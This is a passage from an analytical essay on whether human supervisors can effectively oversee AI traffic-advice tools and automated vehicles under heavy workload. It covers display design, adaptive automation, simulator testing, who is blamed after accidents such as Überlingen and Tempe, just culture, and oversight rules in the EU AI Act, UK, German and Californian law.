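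Better displays mainly help with noticing and understanding. The screen could show the assumed climb rate beside the actual one, and draw the flight's future altitude as a band that widens with uncertainty. It could also show what the tool will do next, such as which instruction it will suggest. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people evaluate a computer agent's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. Participants were better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they could see the agent's reasoning and the uncertainty in its predictions, and they did not report more workload. Gaube and colleagues are more cautious and cite research in which explanations did not reliably lead to understanding or good interventions.

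Explanations also take time to read. If reading an explanation adds five seconds to each 12-second check, checking 3.5 suggestions a minute takes 59.5 seconds, which leaves the supervisor almost no time for the radar. The mismatch in climb rates therefore has to be visible at a glance.

Adaptive automation takes on more of the work as load rises. For example, when suggestions exceed three a minute, the tool could start sending routine instructions, such as a change of radio frequency, without approval. If this left the supervisor with two suggestions a minute to check, noticing would take 30 seconds again and the peak total would fall to 145 seconds, just inside the limit. The tool should return the work to the supervisor only once the rate falls well below three a minute, or it would keep switching.

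Pietro Aricò and colleagues (2016) tried adaptive automation with 12 student controllers in a realistic simulator in Toulouse. Software estimated the students' workload from brain activity and switched on extra help when the workload was high. The help came on mostly in demanding traffic and reduced their workload. These results don't show whether the students would have caught a mistake by the automation. In a simpler air traffic task, David Kaber and colleagues (2005) found that people coped better when adaptive automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed the situation or made decisions. That is a reason to automate routine messages before conflict solutions.

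The drawback is that nobody checks those messages. In the example, the tool would send 90 unchecked instructions an hour at the peak. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the tool would send a dangerous instruction about every 11 hours of peak traffic.

With an automatic trigger for extra staff, overloaded people do not have to judge their own workload. Suppose a colleague needs eight minutes to return from a break and take a briefing. In the Washington tower, a trigger set at ten aircraft would have gone off at least 13 minutes before the collision. The colleague would have started work about five minutes before the collision, as long as nobody cancelled the call when traffic dropped back to eight. A trigger set at twelve would have left about 90 seconds. But ten is easy to choose in hindsight, and on other evenings that threshold might call people back several times unnecessarily. The evidence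 for such triggers comes mostly from accidents in which nobody asked for help, so it does not show how well they would work in daily use.

A second observer provides another chance to catch the failure. If two observers each miss a quarter of failures independently, both miss about 6 percent (0.25 × 0.25). But if the second misses 60 percent of the failures the first misses, both miss 15 percent. Observers tend to miss the same things when they share a display or hear the same mistaken assurance, as the Washington supervisor did. They may also rely on each other. Dietlind Cymek (2018) found that people checked an automated system less often when a partner was monitoring it too. The second observer should therefore work from different information, such as the radar without the tool's suggestions, and have few other duties.

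Practising manual control can help people monitor automation as well as take over from it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and they then detected more of the automation's failures. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Controllers' work is almost entirely mental, so without practice they may lose more of their skill than pilots do.

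When no design fits the budget, the centre needs a safe reduced service. Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic organisations have basic backup systems with just enough functions to land every aircraft. But if the centre switches off a faulty tool, the supervisor has to find and solve all the conflicts without it. If one person can handle nine aircraft without the tool and the sector holds 14, there are five too many. The centre therefore has to keep traffic low enough for the supervisor and any available colleagues to handle a failure, which limits how much extra traffic the tool can justify.

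### EASA's guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers many of these measures in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI helps a person under a fixed division of tasks, from collaboration, in which the two can reassign tasks in real time. Its objectives for "human-AI teaming" apply to collaboration. The hypothetical tool would probably count as assistance if it only made suggestions, but it would start to look like collaboration if it took over routine messages at busy times.

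Developers should give users information relevant to their current task and enough time to check or veto the AI's next action. Users should also be able to change how tasks are divided between them and the AI. When part of the system fails, the AI should identify the problem and explain what the user will lose if somebody switches it off. Such a warning could have helped the controller at Überlingen.

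EASA also wants the AI to detect poor decisions under time pressure, perhaps from stress in the user's voice, and propose something better. This might help a supervisor who has fixated on the wrong solution, but it also gives an overloaded person another proposal to assess. EASA partly recognises this difficulty, since it recommends short explanations in urgent situations and accepts that in some of them a real-time explanation has no benefit.

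The guidance calls for "timely" information and "sufficient time" to act but sets no number of seconds. That is reasonable for a document that covers both cockpits and control rooms, but each developer still has to work out a time budget. The objectives describe what a good design should do, and a developer could meet them on paper without showing that a busy controller can catch a mistake.

EASA is still extending the framework. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue for comment, which adds advanced automation with the human at a distance or absent. It had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but the agency did not list one in a September 2026 summary of its recent work, written for a conference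 of aviation authorities. In that summary, EASA (2026) says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

### Testing the role

A centre can use a simulator to test whether its own staff can carry out the oversight role under load. Supervisors would know that a failure might occur in one of the year's refresher sessions, but not when or what kind. The tool should make a wrong but plausible suggestion, because a blank screen is much easier to notice. Traffic should be at the highest level the centre would allow, and the supervisor should have all their usual other duties, including radio and telephone calls.

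Testers should stage some failures in the last half hour of the longest permitted stretch of work. The students Thackray and Touchstone tested took nine seconds longer to notice a conflict at the end of two hours than at the start. Adding nine seconds would raise the adaptive design's peak total from 145 to 154 seconds, so the design would pass with a fresh supervisor but fail with a tired one. Testing peak traffic and long shifts separately could miss this.

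The centre should set its pass criteria before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to call a narrow escape a success. Hypothetical criteria might be:

| Measure | Pass criterion at peak load, early and late in the shift |
|---|---|
| Dangerous failures corrected before loss of separation | At least 95 percent |
| Good suggestions wrongly rejected | At most 2 percent |
| Other aircraft in the sector | No loss of separation during the response |
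| Change to reduced service, if needed | Complete within five minutes |

Without a limit on wrong rejections, a supervisor could pass by rejecting everything. A supervisor who solves the planted problem by neglecting the rest of the traffic would fail the third criterion.

Proving a high success rate takes many trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that supervisors correct at least 95 percent of failures, the centre would need 59 successes in a row (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). To show with the same confidence that they correct at least 99 percent, it would need 299. As in the experiment on takeovers, each trial needs a different person, so smaller centres would have to pool their results. Detecting a bad design takes far fewer trials. If half of all supervisors respond too late, the chance of ten successes in a row is about one in 1,000.

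No published trial seems to have tested human supervisors of AI traffic advice in this way. The nearest model is Project Bluebird's examination of the agents Hawk and Falcon, which used hidden exercises and independent instructors. Carvell and colleagues left human factors, such as resilience after a mistake, out of the agents' assessment and call them a critical part of future work. They also set no absolute pass mark, because an assessor weighs the instructors' written evidence. This suits a judgement of technique, but a supervisor who has 150 seconds to act can be passed or failed on whether they act in time. The EU project SafeTeam is assessing AI assistants for pilots and controllers, and its concerns include workload and situational awareness, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

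### Do simulations flatter the people tested?

Supervisors in a simulator know that they are being watched and that something is likely to go wrong. They may be more alert than on a normal shift, so a supervisor who passes could still miss the same failure at work.

Casner and colleagues found evidence for this objection in 2013, when they tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that pilots regularly practise. The pilots responded well and consistently when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Adding surprise only partly corrects a simulator test's overestimate of performance, because even the surprised pilots knew they were in a simulator.

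Supervisors can also perform worse in a simulator than at work if the controls are unfamiliar or their usual colleagues are missing. Instructors can check for this by giving them ordinary traffic first. If they handle it normally and then miss a simulated failure, the centre has good reason to reject the design. A pass is weaker evidence that the design works, since supervisors will probably be less alert on an ordinary shift.

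Airport security tests screeners during real work by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Screeners learn that a weapon was not there only after they respond. An air traffic control tool could likewise make an occasional faulty suggestion, with a lock to stop the tool from sending the instruction if the supervisor approved it. Controllers could reasonably object that the fake suggestions would distract them from real aircraft and that the lock might fail. A control centre could limit the fakes to quiet periods, but it would still need a simulator to test supervisors at peak load.

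The centre could also measure how much faster people respond in its simulator than at work. Pilots sometimes read back an instruction wrongly in both settings, and recordings show how long the controller takes to correct them. If corrections took six seconds in the simulator and nine at work, the centre could multiply its simulated noticing times by 1.5. In the example, noticing would then take 45 seconds instead of 30. The design would still pass at normal load, with a total of 135 seconds, but it would fail at peak load with adaptive automation, with a total of 160 seconds.

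## Who is responsible when an overloaded supervisor fails?

A simulator test can show, before anybody is hurt, that an oversight role is impossible to perform. After an accident, someone has to decide whether responsibility lies with the person who missed the danger or with the people who decided how much that person had to watch.

Supporters of individual accountability point out that controllers have licences and legal authority because lives depend on their attention, and that passengers cannot check whether anybody is watching. Penalties may also deter neglect. Those who focus on working conditions reply that an overloaded person does not choose to forget an aircraft. Prison sentences do not increase the number of aircraft a person can track, and the next controller at the same desk will face the same traffic.

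The dispute is partly about which individuals to hold responsible. Managers at Skyguide tolerated the night-time arrangement at Zurich, and managers at Uber decided to put one operator in each test car instead of two. The managers had months to consider these decisions, while the controller and the operator had seconds to act. But a criminal court usually has to connect a death to a particular person's conduct, which is harder when the fault lies in a staffing decision than when someone gave a wrong instruction.

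### Prosecutions and dismissals

After the Zagreb collision, a Yugoslav court tried eight of the control centre's staff and convicted only Gradimir Tasić, who had been controlling the upper sector alone. The court sentenced him to seven years in prison. Controllers abroad campaigned for him, and he left prison in November 1978 after a little over two years. A second committee had spread the blame more widely, but news of this did not come out until 1982.

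In the Überlingen case, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide in September 2007 and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended one-year prison sentences and the fourth was fined. The controller on duty was not among the defendants because a man whose wife and two children died in the collision had killed him in 2004, so it is impossible to know whether the court would have convicted him too.

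In the Tempe case, prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had been listening to the television show while checking work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of her plea, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

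The first people to face dismissal over the LaGuardia collision were two controllers who were away from the tower when the jet hit the fire truck. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported in August that the FAA wanted to fire them and that they had gone home early that night. Officials told Reuters that both were supposed to be on duty at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *FAA moves to fire two controllers who left work* (2026).

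The FAA is seeking to fire the two controllers on grounds of time card fraud. Fox 5 NY's *FAA looks to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly runway crash*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they are among about a dozen controllers the agency has taken steps to fire in the same inquiry. Claiming pay for hours not worked can justify dismissal even if it causes no harm, so the agency does not have to prove that another controller would have prevented the collision. Transportation Secretary Duffy nevertheless raised the issue of workload, saying that such people "unfairly add additional work to their fellow controllers".

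Controllers call leaving before the end of a shift an "early shove". Tom Lintner, who once worked in the LaGuardia tower, explained its origins in NPR's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026). When a controller's last break falls at the end of a shift, a manager can easily justify letting that person spend it going home. One controller told Reuters that many facilities had allowed this for years. Jalopnik's *FAA Fires Two LaGuardia Controllers For Leaving Work Early Before Fatal Crash* reports that veteran controllers told the New York Times that supervisors used it to reward overworked staff. Press accounts do not establish whether a supervisor approved these two departures. If one did, the case against the controllers is weaker and the supervisor shares the responsibility.

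It is also unclear how much the absences mattered. The NTSB's preliminary report described two controllers as standard for that shift and hour, so the pair who left presumably belonged to an earlier, overlapping shift. But several controllers told Reuters that on such a busy night, colleagues would typically have stayed late or come in to help. Boston 25 News' *Two air traffic controllers left work early before LaGuardia crash* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as saying that the airport had double its normal traffic. Reuters had earlier counted only about a third more flights than average that night, though the two figures may cover different periods.

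The controllers' union said only that it was discussing the allegations with the FAA. By early December 2026, no news of a final decision had appeared. Federal employees generally get notice and a chance to reply before a dismissal takes effect, although Jalopnik's headline describes the two as already fired. AVweb reported that the pay agreement the FAA and the union reached in October includes employee time tracking. Better records should discourage unapproved departures and could also correct official staffing figures, which count people who have already gone home.

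### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

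The claim is partly about who takes the blame and partly about how much control that person had:

| Case | Who faced punishment | Control over what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | The controller on duty | Gave the last instruction, with a false height on his screen and seconds to answer |
| Überlingen | Four managers | None that night, but could have changed the working arrangements beforehand |
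| Tempe | The operator | Could steer and brake, but could not change the software |
| LaGuardia | Two absent controllers (outcome pending) | None over the runway, but could have stayed at work |

The Tempe case fits best because the company had switched off one braking system and restricted another, then relied on the operator to make up for both, and only she faced criminal charges. But she had some control, since an attentive operator would have had a few seconds to respond. The difficulty of watching for hours is a weaker excuse for an operator who is not looking than for one who is looking but fails to notice something.

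The same pattern of blame followed the Zagreb collision, which involved very little automation, so automation is not needed to produce it. Courts and employers may find it easier to blame whoever acted last. The Überlingen collision is a counterexample, because the judges held the controller's managers responsible. But it is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because the controller was dead and could not have been tried with them.

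The LaGuardia dismissals only partly match Elish's description. The two controllers were not operating the system that failed, and they are accused of choosing to leave early. However, the proceedings could still draw attention away from a schedule that put two people in the tower on a night of heavy delays. Lintner pointed out that the FAA both provides and regulates air traffic control. The agency judging the early departures is therefore also responsible for the schedule. He thought people should take controllers' complaints of scapegoating seriously.

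Four well-known cases cannot show how often the nearest person takes the blame. To find that out, researchers would have to start from a complete list of serious accidents, including those that led to no charges, and compare who faced punishment with what each person could have done differently.

### Just culture

Aviation has a compromise between punishing individuals and excusing them, called just culture. EU Regulation 376/2014, on reporting aviation incidents, defines it as a culture in which front-line staff should not be punished for actions, omissions or decisions that are in keeping with their experience and training. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not protected.

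The main argument for the principle is that employers need controllers to report their own errors. Most errors cause no accident, and often only the person who made the error knows about it. A controller who expects punishment has good reason to keep quiet, and the employer then cannot correct problems it doesn't know about, such as a confusing display or an overloaded position. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect controllers who reported their errors. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an industry guide, reports that the Danish air traffic control provider received 980 reports in the first year, up from at most 15 a year before. The increase does not necessarily mean that traffic became safer.

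Deciding whether someone is to blame for an error takes judgement. One aid is the substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason included in his 1997 book on organisational accidents. A person passes if a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. The Potomac controller, who postponed an advisory while several crews called at once, would probably pass. So would the Überlingen controller, who was looking at the wrong screen because he had two to watch.

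The test works less well when a bad habit is common. If most operators on a dull route look at their phones, a substitute probably would too, and the test excuses everyone. Early departures raise the same problem. If supervisors tolerated them for years, leaving early is weak evidence of one person's bad character, although entering false hours on a time card is still deliberate. An employer could fairly announce that it will enforce the rule from then on, but punishing people for what their managers had allowed is harder to defend.

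Personal duty makes most sense for choices people make before the load peaks. A controller can decide whether to stay until the end of a shift, an operator can put a phone away, and a supervisor can decide whether to split two positions while there is still time for a briefing. Threats of punishment can influence these decisions, but they will not help a controller remember one aircraft among twelve. A duty to refuse excessive work could also help if employers backed it. The Zurich controller at first refused to give up his telephone lines, and a rule making that refusal final would have protected him more than a general duty to be careful.

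Just culture does not bind prosecutors, because the EU regulation leaves national criminal law in place. A controller whose employer treats an error as honest can still face charges over a death. Organisations can also apply the principle selectively, forgiving the controller without ever examining the manager who set the workload.

### What the law requires of human oversight

Criminal courts deal with overload after somebody has died. Legislators could limit it in advance by capping the work one person may supervise, fixing a staffing ratio or requiring companies to prove that oversight works when the workload is high. Recent laws on automated systems mostly do none of these.

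Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

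Neither article limits how much one overseer may handle. *Article 14* sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify somebody remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

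The word "effectively" could set a high standard, but nobody has settled how to measure effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is hard to define when oversight is truly effective, or when overseers understand a system well enough. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act puts this duty mainly on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Workload is part of that context. A controller who understands automation bias may still approve a bad suggestion with only 12 seconds to check it. An employer could then point to the training and blame the controller, much as Elish would predict.

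These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. For uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products covered by the safety laws in section A of the Act's Annex I, it is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

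Even then, Article 14 will have little direct effect on air traffic control. The Act puts civil aviation in section B of the same annex, along with the approval of cars and railway equipment, and leaves the details to each sector's own laws. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI used as a safety component, it only has to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA's specifications will therefore matter more to a control centre. But AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic is on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 will apply to it directly.

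Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the fourth view. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in case they need to intervene immediately. The Tempe car, which needed an operator ready to brake, would have failed that test. Some approved vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person on board who is in a position to take control but is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. Any request to take over must give the user enough time to do so, and the vehicle must cope safely if the user does not respond. The immunity ends once that time runs out, so a distracted user can still become liable.

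On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator, normally a company, is responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. The Act does not set how many vehicles one employee may oversee. It leaves the detailed duties to regulations, and the full scheme is planned for the second half of 2027. The Act does make it an offence for companies to give regulators false safety information or withhold it, and senior managers can be personally liable. A manager who concealed how often remote staff fell behind could face prosecution.

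Germany has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles since 2021. This person, who usually works remotely, can switch off the vehicle's driving system and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, but when the vehicle stops in a safe state, the supervisor must contact the passengers and arrange any measures needed for road safety. An ordinance of 2022 sets demanding qualifications, including a technical degree or similar training. But the statute does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor can be responsible for, and if several stop at once, the supervisor has to deal with them one at a time.

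California regulates the training and licensing of remote staff and requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Of these laws, the 30-second limit comes closest to a test of staffing under load, because a company with too few staff would miss it during a blackout. When a driverless car breaks a traffic law, police can also send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which puts the first responsibility on the company instead of the remote agent.

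| Law | Limit on workload | Staffing | Proof that oversight works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Competent people; two for some biometric matches | Oversight must be effective, but with no set measure |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None in the Act | A licensed operator; no ratio | Left largely to regulations |
| German road traffic law | None | A qualified technical supervisor; no ratio | No required test of a supervisor under peak load |
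| California rules | No general limit | Trained and licensed remote staff; no general ratio | A 30-second limit for answering emergency officials |

A fixed ratio of vehicles to supervisors can be a poor guide to workload, because forty vehicles that rarely need help may be less work than four that need it constantly. A ratio that is right today could also be needlessly strict after a software update. A regulator could avoid both problems with a performance standard, letting each company choose its own ratio if it showed, in a surprise test at peak demand, that its staff answered correctly and in time.

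### A rule that stops the operation

The FAA (2010) told American control towers that the supervisor's position "should not" be combined with any other during "line up and wait", in which a controller sends an airplane onto the runway to wait for take-off clearance. A Los Angeles controller forgot an airplane in that position in 1991. In 2025 the FAA's *N JO 7210.959 Watch Supervision Assignments* stressed the value of a separate supervisor more generally, but left the staffing to management's discretion.

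Since 24 November 2026, a tower has needed a separate supervisor whenever it uses the "line up and wait" procedure. IBTimes UK's *New FAA 'Line Up and Wait' Rule Hits Thanksgiving* explains that the tower also may not combine local control with ground control while using it. A tower without enough staff to meet these requirements must stop using the procedure. At LaGuardia in March, the ground controller was also in charge of the tower. A tower with that arrangement could no longer use the procedure.

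The rule puts the duty on the facility before anyone makes an error, and the airport loses some capacity if the facility cannot meet that duty. The FAA told CNN that the change would not affect airport operations, but the day before it took effect, a Southwest pilot at Albuquerque predicted delays and the controller agreed. The rule does not ensure that the supervisor will notice a danger. On the night of the Potomac collision, the Washington supervisor was not controlling traffic himself, and he still saw no reason to split the positions.
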